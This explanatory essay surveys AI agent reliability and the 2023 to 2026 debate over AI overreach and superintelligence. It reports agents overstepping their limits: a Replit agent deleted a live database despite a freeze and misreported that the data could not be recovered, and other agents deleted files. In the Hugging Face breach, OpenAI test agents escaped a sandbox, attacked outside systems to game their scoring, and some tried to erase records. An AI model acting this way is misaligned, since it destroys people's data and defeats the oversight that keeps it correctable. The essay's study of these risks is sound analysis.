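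The group also asked each agent how confident it was after every task. In recent models, average stated confidence matches the success rate better than it used to. But an agent that claimed 80% confidence on every task and succeeded on 80% of them would match perfectly without helping its user tell which tasks had failed. To be useful for that, confidence has to be higher on successes than on failures. It was higher on successes in customer-service tasks, and recent models have generally improved at this. On open-ended research tasks, they have not noticeably improved, and some of the newest models got worse.

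The newest models broke the rules much less often on customer-service tasks, and most violations were not severe. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Rabanser and colleagues recommend that organisations require an agent to reach minimum scores for consistency and safety before it leaves its trial, as aviation authorities do before an aircraft enters service. Few companies seem to have done this.

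### Agents' Last Exam

*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) tests agents on long pieces of professional work. More than 250 experts helped write over a thousand tasks, such as designing a circuit board, parsing a company's annual report or finding out why a payment system keeps failing. A program rather than a language model checks each result against a hidden reference solution. In June 2026 the average success rate on the hardest group of tasks was below 1%. The highest overall pass rate at the time was 24.0%, for GPT-5.5, according to The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%*.

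By 1 October the best agent passed 38.2%, as Snorkel AI's *Benchmarks for what frontier AI hasn't solved* lists it. Snorkel AI funds the test, which a centre at the University of California, Berkeley, helps to lead. A newer version with 122 public tasks had these leaders on 23 November, in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*:

| Model | Tasks fully completed | Average score with partial credit |
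|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 45.9% | 77.4% |
| Kimi 3.1 Pro | 43.4% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 71.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6% | 73.1% |

The tasks changed between versions, so part of the rise since June may come from changes to the test. The order of the four leaders means little, because Gemini 4 Carbon finished only four more tasks than GPT-6 Astra.

The second column matters to anyone who checks an agent's work. If a completed task gets full marks, Gemini 4 Carbon averaged (77.4 − 45.9) / 54.1 ≈ 58% on the tasks it failed. Most of this failed work was neither blank nor obvious nonsense. A half-correct survival analysis or circuit board can look finished, and a reviewer may need nearly as much skill to find the fault as to do the job.

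### Replit, Kiro and a professor's lecture notes

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with an agent from Replit, whose service writes programs from plain instructions. He had told the agent to freeze the code and change nothing without his permission, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. The agent's messages attributed the deletion to panic and said the data couldn't be recovered. Lemkin tried the restore function anyway and got the data back.

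The reference to panic is generated text and isn't evidence of what went wrong inside the model. The freeze existed only as words in a prompt, and the agent still had permission to delete the database. Most adults would understand that a freeze rules out deletion, so this was partly a failure to apply something obvious. But software teams had long kept test databases apart from live ones so that one bad command couldn't destroy real records. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised, and the company began to separate test and live databases automatically. It also introduced a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

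The second case is disputed. In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported, citing Amazon employees, that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had caused a 13-hour interruption at Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), in December 2025. Engineers had let Kiro make changes to a system, and it had decided to delete and rebuild the system's environment. Amazon blamed user error, not AI, saying that an engineer's account had broader permissions than it should have and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It also said the interruption affected only the service customers use to examine their costs, in one region.

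The two accounts are compatible. The permissions explain why Kiro could delete the environment, but not why it did. A human engineer with the same access could have done it too, though few would rebuild a live system to fix a fault in it. Amazon later required a colleague's approval for access to live systems. The rule is sensible for people as well, and it means that someone with common sense will look at such a plan before it is carried out.

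In late 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes and went to lunch. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, he came back to a message saying that the agent had accidentally deleted his current syllabus and a year of class notes. He made the exchange public as a warning. He recovered the files from Dropbox, which had kept copies.

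In October the newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent with access to a production company's server had deleted the finished season of the Swedish version of the television show *The Challenge* weeks before its premiere. The broadcaster, TV4, blamed human error and a failed backup, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. Digital Trends' *A TV show's entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* reports that editors must cut the season again from the raw footage and that it will now appear in 2027. It remains unclear whether an agent deleted the season, but a working backup would have limited the damage either way.

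### Agents in bank accounts

On 22 October Gary Marcus published a post under a headline about American banks "taking hits from AI agents". He was responding to a day of alarming news, including an Axios report that several large banks had found unauthorised agents inside customers' accounts. Some agents had contacted the banks' call centres without being specifically told to, according to Journal de l'économie's *Des bots d'IA entrent dans les comptes bancaires des utilisateurs sans invitation*.

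The reports don't establish widespread unauthorised transfers or any customer losses, as IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* notes, so they support a weaker claim than the headline. Morgan Stanley blocked outside agents but told reporters it had not seen any rogue ones on its systems, according to Hindustan Times' *Major US banks take steps*. Richard Wurster, chief executive of the brokerage Charles Schwab, said his firm didn't have to block agents often.

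Banks' responses to agents are better documented than the agents' actions. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* reports that JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Charles Schwab don't let outside agents act in customers' accounts, although customers can still let other software read their balances. Wells Fargo allows agents at the customer's own risk, and its terms from 24 November 2026 treat whatever the agent does as authorised by the customer. JPMorgan will apply a similar rule from January 2027.

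Banks have a real security reason to keep agents out. Some customers gave agents their passwords, and a bank can't distinguish software that logs in with a customer's password from the customer. The banks also have a commercial reason. An agent could move a household's money from a current account that pays about 0.1% interest to an alternative that pays 3.3% or more, which could cost banks $47 billion a year, according to one estimate. Customers may therefore lose a useful service partly because it would earn them more interest at the banks' expense.

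The new terms make the customer pay for an agent's mistakes, though the customer may never have seen it make one. Air Canada tried to avoid responsibility for its chatbot and failed, but the airline had supplied that software, whereas here the customer chooses the agent and gives it the password. Journal de l'économie reports that customers would be very unlikely to get their money back, because American law doesn't treat a loss as fraud when the customer willingly gave access.

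### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' cybersecurity skills in an environment that should have kept them off the internet. Without instructions from any person, some of the agents got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. METR investigated independently and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

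According to Nolan, OpenAI's early explanation was that the model inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test answers and went looking for them. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test scored them, not to steal the answers, though either would have helped them score better.

Marcus thinks the agents lacked understanding. In a PBS NewsHour interview by Brangham and Norris, he said that one can't simply tell such systems not to cause harm or steal and expect them to understand. But he also read out a message in which an agent described the attack as "arguably unauthorized". That description was correct, and the attack went ahead anyway. Marcus could reply that a system can produce the right words without understanding them. Even so, the failure resembles cases in which models pointed out that a request was impossible and carried it out anyway, not cases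 in which a system lacked the relevant fact.

The agents' goal explains more of their behaviour. Almost anyone sitting an exam knows not to break into another building to get the marking scheme, but a score doesn't include that condition unless the test's designers build it in. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system scores well without doing the work the score was meant to measure. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told Nolan that recent models do this more often than earlier ones. Bostrom and Russell had warned about goals that leave out something people care about. These agents were far from superintelligent, but they were capable enough for the omission to cause real damage. A weaker system would probably never have got out.

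The most avoidable failure, though, was by people at OpenAI. They did not keep the agents isolated, and their monitoring did not stop the agents when the agents' own messages mentioned that they might be acting without permission. Marcus called the missing precautions basic, and he is convincing on this point. Better training might have made the agents less likely to attack, but nobody can yet guarantee that it would work for hundreds of agents at once. Effective isolation and someone watching the messages would have helped whatever the agents' goals were.

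### What companies changed

OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic had disclosed at the end of July that its own models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. It halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. On 20 September an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got past a restriction on internet access, and the company then paused much more of the work in which its most capable models use tools. By then the heads of the leading laboratories were publicly discussing a slower pace of development.

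Banks also put tighter limits on the agents they run themselves, according to Mediafax's *Băncile americane, în alertă din cauza inteligenței artificiale*, which cites Reuters. They shortened the time an agent may work alone, restricted its access to passwords and activity logs, and separated test systems from live ones. Some also capped the number of operations an agent can perform, built ways to shut it off quickly, and prepared other ways to process loans and check for fraud while it is off. The account relies on four unnamed sources, but the measures are ordinary engineering. They reduce the number of cases an error can reach and the harm in each, which are N and s in the formula for expected harm, but they don't make the agent more reliable.

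### Where agents have worked

Agents have been most successful in programming, and AI companies use them heavily on their own software. METR examined Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026, including data on unreleased models. It concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but calls that number very uncertain.

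Staff estimates were much higher. In informal polls, employees who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and a company doesn't speed up as much as its individual employees do. Programmers in METR's earlier trial had also overestimated their gains.

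The main result is also open to doubt. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, saying that it would help other developers, so outsiders largely have to trust METR's judgement. The index behind the estimate covers tasks that are easy to check, and may exaggerate the real improvement. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration. METR says it is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause, but this does not rule out other kinds of spending.

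If the estimate is even roughly right, agents that fail often can still be very useful. At Anthropic the models worked mainly as assistants, under researchers' control. Programming also suits this arrangement unusually well, because tests catch many errors quickly and programmers can restore an earlier version of their code. METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. The results so far come from agents whose work people were still directing, so they can't show how well fully autonomous work would go.

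## 2023 to 2026: The dispute over overreach and superintelligence since ChatGPT

Before ChatGPT, it was mostly specialists who debated whether to fear overreach or superintelligence. Within six months of its release, two public appeals had made the question political. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangers from technology, published a letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI signed the statement. Gary Marcus signed the pause letter but not the statement, according to CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023).

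People have since settled into roughly four positions, which differ over how capable the machines will become and who needs restraining.

### Present harm comes first

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru co-wrote a 2021 paper that called language models "stochastic parrots". They argued that such a model strings words together by probability, without reference to meaning, and that readers supply the meaning. Days after the pause letter, they and their co-authors replied that imagined future minds were drawing attention away from what companies were already doing. They cited the use of people's work without consent, the exploitation of workers, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few firms. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and answer for their products. Deborah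 Raji's group, which had documented AI products that didn't work, reached a similar conclusion about priorities.

Bender made a related complaint in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* quotes her objecting to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". On this view, journalists believe industry insiders and treat outside critics as mere sceptics, while enthusiasts and people who predict doom both advertise how powerful the technology is.

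The evidence for present harm is the firmest in the dispute. Courts, auditors and investigators have documented Michigan's false accusations and the death in Tempe. But these cases are little evidence of how dangerous later machines will be. The complaint about expertise applies better to Coxon than to Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks and resigned from Google in 2023 to speak more freely. Hinton called a risk of more than 10% within ten years "not unreasonable". His work on neural networks doesn't make him an authority on how civilisations end, though it is hard to say who would be one.

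### A normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI may change the world as much as electricity did, but deny that it will do so suddenly or that people should think of it as a new species. They treat the invention of better methods, the development of products and the spread of those products through workplaces as separate processes. A laboratory can improve a method in months, but adoption can take decades because organisations have to change how they work, and they change slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners had redesigned the buildings to suit the motors, which took about forty years.

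Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power. They think a machine can do only what people let it do, and that familiar methods, such as audits, monitoring, limited permissions and automatic shut-offs, can keep it under adequate control. They respond to the paperclip story by arguing that a machine that took its instructions so literally would fail at small jobs long before anyone trusted it with large ones. They oppose restricting advanced AI to a few companies because that would concentrate power, and they want society to become better at withstanding attacks and accidents.

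Robotaxis fit this account well. Waymo expanded city by city over more than a decade, and Cruise went out of business after one badly handled crash. But the account depends on people noticing small failures and withholding power, and people don't always do that. Michigan's agency kept its fraud software running for more than a year after judges began to object, and bank customers gave their passwords to agents while reports of deleted files were circulating.

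The computer scientist and writer Cal Newport is more dismissive of superintelligence. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport (2026) writes that nobody knows how to build it or whether it is possible. He thinks AI companies avoid this difficulty by claiming that their models will invent the missing methods, an idea that dates from the 1960s. METR's estimate of Anthropic's faster progress is some evidence that models can help build better ones, but it is not evidence of runaway improvement.

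### If anyone builds it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, think nearly everything else is secondary to the danger of superintelligence. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they claim that if any group builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", every person on Earth will die. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review* quotes the full sentence.

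Yudkowsky and Soares start from the fact that engineers don't write a model's goals and can't read them off afterwards, so nobody knows what the model will aim for in new circumstances. They compare this with evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because sugar supplied energy. People then invented sweeteners that supply none. They argue that a superintelligence would likewise pursue something close to its training target under training conditions and far from it once it had other options. As in Bostrom's account, it would compete with people for resources and win. Engineers make other technologies safe by learning from failures, but the first serious failure with a superintelligence would leave no chance to learn from it. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want a worldwide halt that governments enforce, by military means if necessary.

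Some reviewers who took the danger seriously were still not persuaded. Transformer's *Book Review* finds the core arguments fairly intuitive but the book a disappointment, and Kraus (2025) treats the case as unproven in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. The comparison with evolution shows that a training process can produce unintended aims, but not that a superintelligence's aims would be bad enough to kill everyone, or that engineers couldn't detect such aims in weaker systems first.

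The superintelligence statement of October 2025, organised by the Future of Life Institute, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely and controllably, and strong public support. It requires less agreement than the book, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could sign the statement but would have to reject the book. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that the first signatories included Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, five Nobel laureates, the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. The institute's earlier letter had no effect on the industry's pace, as The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* notes.

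### Power that nobody can vouch for

Other people think overreach and superintelligence are the same problem at different levels of capability. Marcus's *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, from March 2023, argues that what matters is power, usually in the form of access, rather than intelligence. A person of modest intelligence with the nuclear codes could destroy the world. ITWeb's 2026 opinion piece *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* likewise argues that an AI system with no ambitions of its own can do great harm if people give it access and authority without enough oversight.

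The formula for expected harm near the start of this account helps explain the connection, because both fears concern c, the share of errors that reviewers catch. Reviewers miss an unreliable system's errors because they are bored, rushed or unable to spot a missing condition. They would miss a superintelligence's errors because they couldn't follow what it was doing.

The remedies for overreach and deception still differ. Repeated testing exposes an unreliable system, because it eventually fails a test. However, a very capable system with a bad goal might pass every test, as Bostrom warned. An organisation that required thorough testing before giving a machine power would be well protected against overreach, but possibly not at all against deception.

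### Marcus since 2023

Marcus has moved between these positions. In March 2023 he wrote that neither he nor anyone else knew whether AI would kill everyone. His immediate concern was what he called "mediocre AI", which was unreliable but widely used and connected to other software. He mentioned a 1% chance of catastrophe only as a thought experiment. He described language models as a dress rehearsal for machines that might be harder to control, and thought criticising people for worrying about the wrong risks helped nobody.

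That June Marcus told a reporter that he was not very concerned about extinction "at least for now", because the scenarios weren't concrete (Jammot, 2023, *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*). He worried more about poor control over existing systems, and explained one technical reason for it in Hoffmann's interview *‘Not on the Best Path’*. In 1998 he had trained small neural networks to repeat whatever number they received, using only even numbers in binary form. They could repeat some new even numbers but systematically failed on odd ones. Marcus concluded that networks learn to imitate examples without grasping the rule behind them, so an instruction such as "don't lie" has no reliable effect. Today's models generalise far better than those networks did, but the models that carried out impossible errands show that an instruction can still fail to control what a model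 does.

In May 2025 Marcus thought human extinction vanishingly unlikely, because people are resourceful, genetically varied and spread across the planet. In July he raised his estimate to about 3%. Marcus's *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically* attributes the change to the conduct of Elon Musk and his company xAI, rather than to more intelligent AI. xAI had released Grok 4, which produced antisemitic messages that the company struggled to stop, and Musk had said he would like to be alive to see what AI did even if it turned out badly. Marcus imagined a powerful, reckless person spreading a badly controlled system through robots, information networks and armies. His 3% is therefore an estimate of the risk from overreach, not from Bostrom's scenario.

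Marcus responded to the book by Yudkowsky and Soares with the advice "Don't panic. Don't dismiss" in *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?* (2025). He was less patient in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (2026), where he put the probability of doom as low and the probability of dystopia as high. He feared AI-generated pathogens, wars that disinformation starts or worsens, and attacks on infrastructure. He thought current machines were "too unreliable" rather than too smart, and that people were giving them too much power. He asked the public to boycott generative AI and companies to pause systems that nobody can trust to follow instructions until they could show reliability. He did not want a permanent ban, even on superintelligence. His remedy is close in form to the 2025 statement, but his reasons are different.

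Marcus wants developers to return to deterministic software, which gives the same output for the same input. He observes that no search engine or route planner has ever broken into a website on its own. But Michigan's fraud system also followed fixed rules, which led it to accuse innocent people.

The next day, in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) argued that nobody had explained convincingly how a hostile superintelligence would kill everyone. He also blamed a decade of talk about extinction for making AI companies richer, since investors put in billions more after each warning. He offered no evidence that the warnings caused the investment, which might have come anyway as sales grew. His list of the "doomers'" publicity successes included the pause letter, which he had signed. The post is hard to reconcile with his 2023 advice against attacking people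 for choosing the wrong risk.

By October Marcus expected AI to cost lives and thought self-regulation inadequate, according to *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (Moriarty, 2026). Later that month, in *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?*, he listed fake pornography, fraud, disinformation and a wave of hacking attacks, and wrote that it was easy to argue that generative AI had so far done more harm than good (Marcus, 2026). He didn't establish how many of the attacks depended on AI. He admitted that effects on jobs had been milder than some people feared and that friends had gained a lot from generative AI, mainly in programming. In November, *The great Generative AI unraveling* argued that the models might not improve fast enough to justify the trillions that companies were investing (Marcus, 2026).

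### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Gebru, Bender and Marcus all think that warnings about extinction make it harder to deal with present harm. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They registered their analysis plans in advance and ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants from the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, described harm it was already doing, such as bias, or emphasised its benefits. The researchers then measured how worried participants were about various risks.

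Headlines about AI catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harm. Participants were much more concerned about present harm than about extinction, whichever headlines they had read. The experiments averaged 3,600 people each, so a large drop in concern about present harm would probably have shown up.

This is good evidence against the idea that worrying more about one danger leaves people less worried about another. The experiments didn't test whether dangers compete for a legislature's time, space on a newspaper's front page or research funding, which are limited even if individual concern is not. They also measured reactions soon after people read headlines, not the effect of years of coverage. Hoes and Gilardi's results don't address Marcus's claim about investors.

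### Sudden and accumulating catastrophe

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh questions whether present harm and extinction are separate subjects. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), she uses "decisive" for the familiar scenario in which a very advanced machine escapes control and quickly destroys or permanently disables humanity. She calls the alternative "accumulative". In this scenario, smaller harms build up and interact for years, weakening institutions until society collapses after an event that a healthier one would have survived. The main harms she describes are manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and lost trust, economic disruption, and violations of rights.

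A simple way to picture the difference is that a society collapses when

S > R,

where S is the size of a shock and R is the society's resilience. In the decisive scenario S is so large that no realistic R would be enough. In the accumulative one S may be quite ordinary, such as a cyberattack on a power grid, but R has been falling for years because people no longer believe official warnings, companies have dismissed the staff who could run things by hand, and much of the remaining software fails together.

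If Kasirzadeh is right, work on fraud or disinformation also reduces the risk of catastrophe, and a regulator who only tests the most advanced models will miss much of the danger. Her argument also explains how Marcus's "dystopia" could come about, but she doesn't estimate how likely that is. Societies also repair damage, and nobody has a way to measure R, so it would be hard to tell a dangerous decline from a series of unrelated problems. Almost any harm could count as a step towards collapse, which makes the idea hard to refute.

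### What "more pressing" can mean

Marcus and Davis said in 2019 that overreach was a more pressing danger than superintelligence. Much of the argument since then has been between people who mean different things by "more pressing", and which danger ranks higher depends on the meaning used.

| Sense of "more pressing" | Overreach | Superintelligence | Comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| More likely | Already happening | Estimates of disaster range from under 1% to near certainty if anyone builds it | Overreach |
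| More harmful | Deaths and losses that societies have so far survived | Possibly the death of everyone | Superintelligence |
| Sooner | Now | In years, in decades or never | Overreach |
| Easier to reduce | Known methods, such as backups and limited permissions | No agreed method except not building it | Overreach |
| More neglected | Few companies require minimum reliability | No agreed plan for control | Disputed |

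Overreach wins on most rows, but counting rows is no way to decide, because the rows aren't independent. Economists usually multiply likelihood by size. Suppose overreach kills D people in the coming decade. An extinction risk p over the same period has the same expected toll when

p = D / 8 billion.

If D is one million, p is 1 in 8,000, or 0.0125%. On this measure, anyone who thinks the risk from superintelligence is higher than that should rank it first, and counting people not yet born would lower the threshold further. Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who supported Coxon, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. The method's weakness is that nobody can measure such a probability, so it has to be estimated by judgement. Changing the estimate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 reverses the ranking, and no evidence could settle which estimate is right.

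Timing is less simple than the table suggests, because the date to start preparing depends on both when the danger arrives and how long preparation takes. If superintelligence arrived in 2050 and making it safe took 30 years, work should have begun in 2020. If making it safe took only five years, people could work on present problems until 2045. So someone who expects superintelligence late can still call it urgent without contradiction.

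For a person deciding where to put extra money or effort, the relevant quantity is how much that effort would change:

benefit = H × Δp,

where H is the number of lives at stake and Δp is the reduction in risk that the effort buys. A team that reliably prevents 100 deaths a year from faulty medical software is worth more than one that lowers the risk of extinction by one in a billion (8 expected deaths), and less than one that lowers it by one in ten million (800). Nobody can tell those two reductions apart. This gives some support to people who prefer work with measurable results, though it would also have been an argument for ignoring nuclear war in 1960.

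In October 2026, Pope Leo XIV told a meeting at the Vatican that the "most urgent" task was to find international institutions to put ethical principles into practice. Associated Press' *Pope says most urgent challenge facing AI race* reports that he thought the principles were already known and the institutions were missing. Marcus (2026) endorsed the speech in *Report from the Vatican*. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, had helped to sponsor the meeting, so it and Marcus, one of the sharpest critics of such campaigners, could at least agree about oversight.

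In 2023 Marcus objected to ranking AI's present and future dangers. He wrote that sepsis kills fewer people than cancer, and car accidents fewer than either, but nobody concludes that doctors should ignore sepsis or that governments should drop seat-belt laws. He is right where there are enough people to work on both dangers, and some measures, such as isolating agents during tests and monitoring what they do, reduce both. Ranking still matters when remedies conflict. A permanent halt to more capable models could also delay more reliable ones, while rapid development could improve today's products but make future machines harder to control.

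### Capable agents and calls to slow down

Several events of 2026 count against the view that superintelligence is too remote to discuss. Models improved faster than most sceptics expected, and OpenAI and an Anthropic mathematician each claimed to have solved a famous open problem in mathematics. The claim about the Riemann hypothesis was still unverified in November, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Scott Alexander, a blogger who takes the danger seriously, reminded the psychologist that he had been doubting further progress since 2019. Alexander argues that models will keep getting smarter until they surpass people. Pinker objects, much as Davis does, that intelligence is not a single quantity and that a machine can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Recent progress weakens Pinker's doubts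 about what models can do, but it has been fastest where a computer can check the answer.

The Hugging Face breach supports both camps. The weak supervision was plain overreach, but Brangham and Norris reported that some of the agents also tried to delete records of what they had done. Hiding evidence is among the behaviours Bostrom expected of machines with the wrong goals. There are also many lesser cases. *Is This the Singularity?*, a 2026 essay, cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of incidents in which their models had taken questionable steps. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks the models performed and how serious the incidents were.

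Company leaders then began asking for a slower pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries. He immediately committed Anthropic to accepting the evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. But in November Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving", warned that people could lose control of it and urged the industry to leave its "default path".

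Critics such as Bender can reply that such warnings advertise the product. But the warnings also invite regulation and lawsuits, so marketing is unlikely to be the only motive. Still, it is easier for companies to promise restraint than to exercise it. OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses lasted weeks or covered only part of their work, and the agreement that six technology companies signed at the White House in September is voluntary. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #191* reports that Anthropic had been circulating a draft bill in Congress that was weaker than an existing proposal. The calls show that some of the people who know these systems best are worried, but a government can't assume that the companies will act on that worry when doing so would hurt their business.

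### Forecasts decades apart

Experts disagree about when any of this will matter. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning AI that outperforms highly skilled professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the experts' median date was 2050. For "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events, it was 2047. In July, forecasters on the public site Metaculus estimated that the first general AI system would arrive in October 2032. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May that there was roughly a 60% chance that an AI would build its own successor with no human involvement by the end of 2028.

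Part of the gap comes from definitions. Clark's event concerns one kind of work in one industry, whereas the institute's panel had to imagine machines outperforming lawyers, managers and teachers. A company might automate AI research in 2029 while automating the other professions takes until 2045. The rest is disagreement, and neither side has forecast reliably. Optimists have promised general machine intelligence since the 1950s, while the institute says that recent test results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates progress. Newport, who is confident that superintelligence is many inventions away, and Hinton, who warns that Congress has "maybe a year", both claim more precision than these forecasts allow.

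The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts under Bengio's chairmanship with nominees from over 30 countries, takes no side on the dates. It calls the capabilities of leading models jagged, and it lists unreliable behaviour and loss of control together as malfunctions. It cites plenty of existing evidence of unreliability, and considers agents riskier because people have less chance to step in. It defines loss of control as a system operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. The experts disagreed about how likely this is, but judged that current systems lacked the necessary abilities and were improving in relevant ones.

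They published that judgement in February, five months before the Hugging Face breach. The breach doesn't meet their definition because OpenAI contained the agents, though only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.
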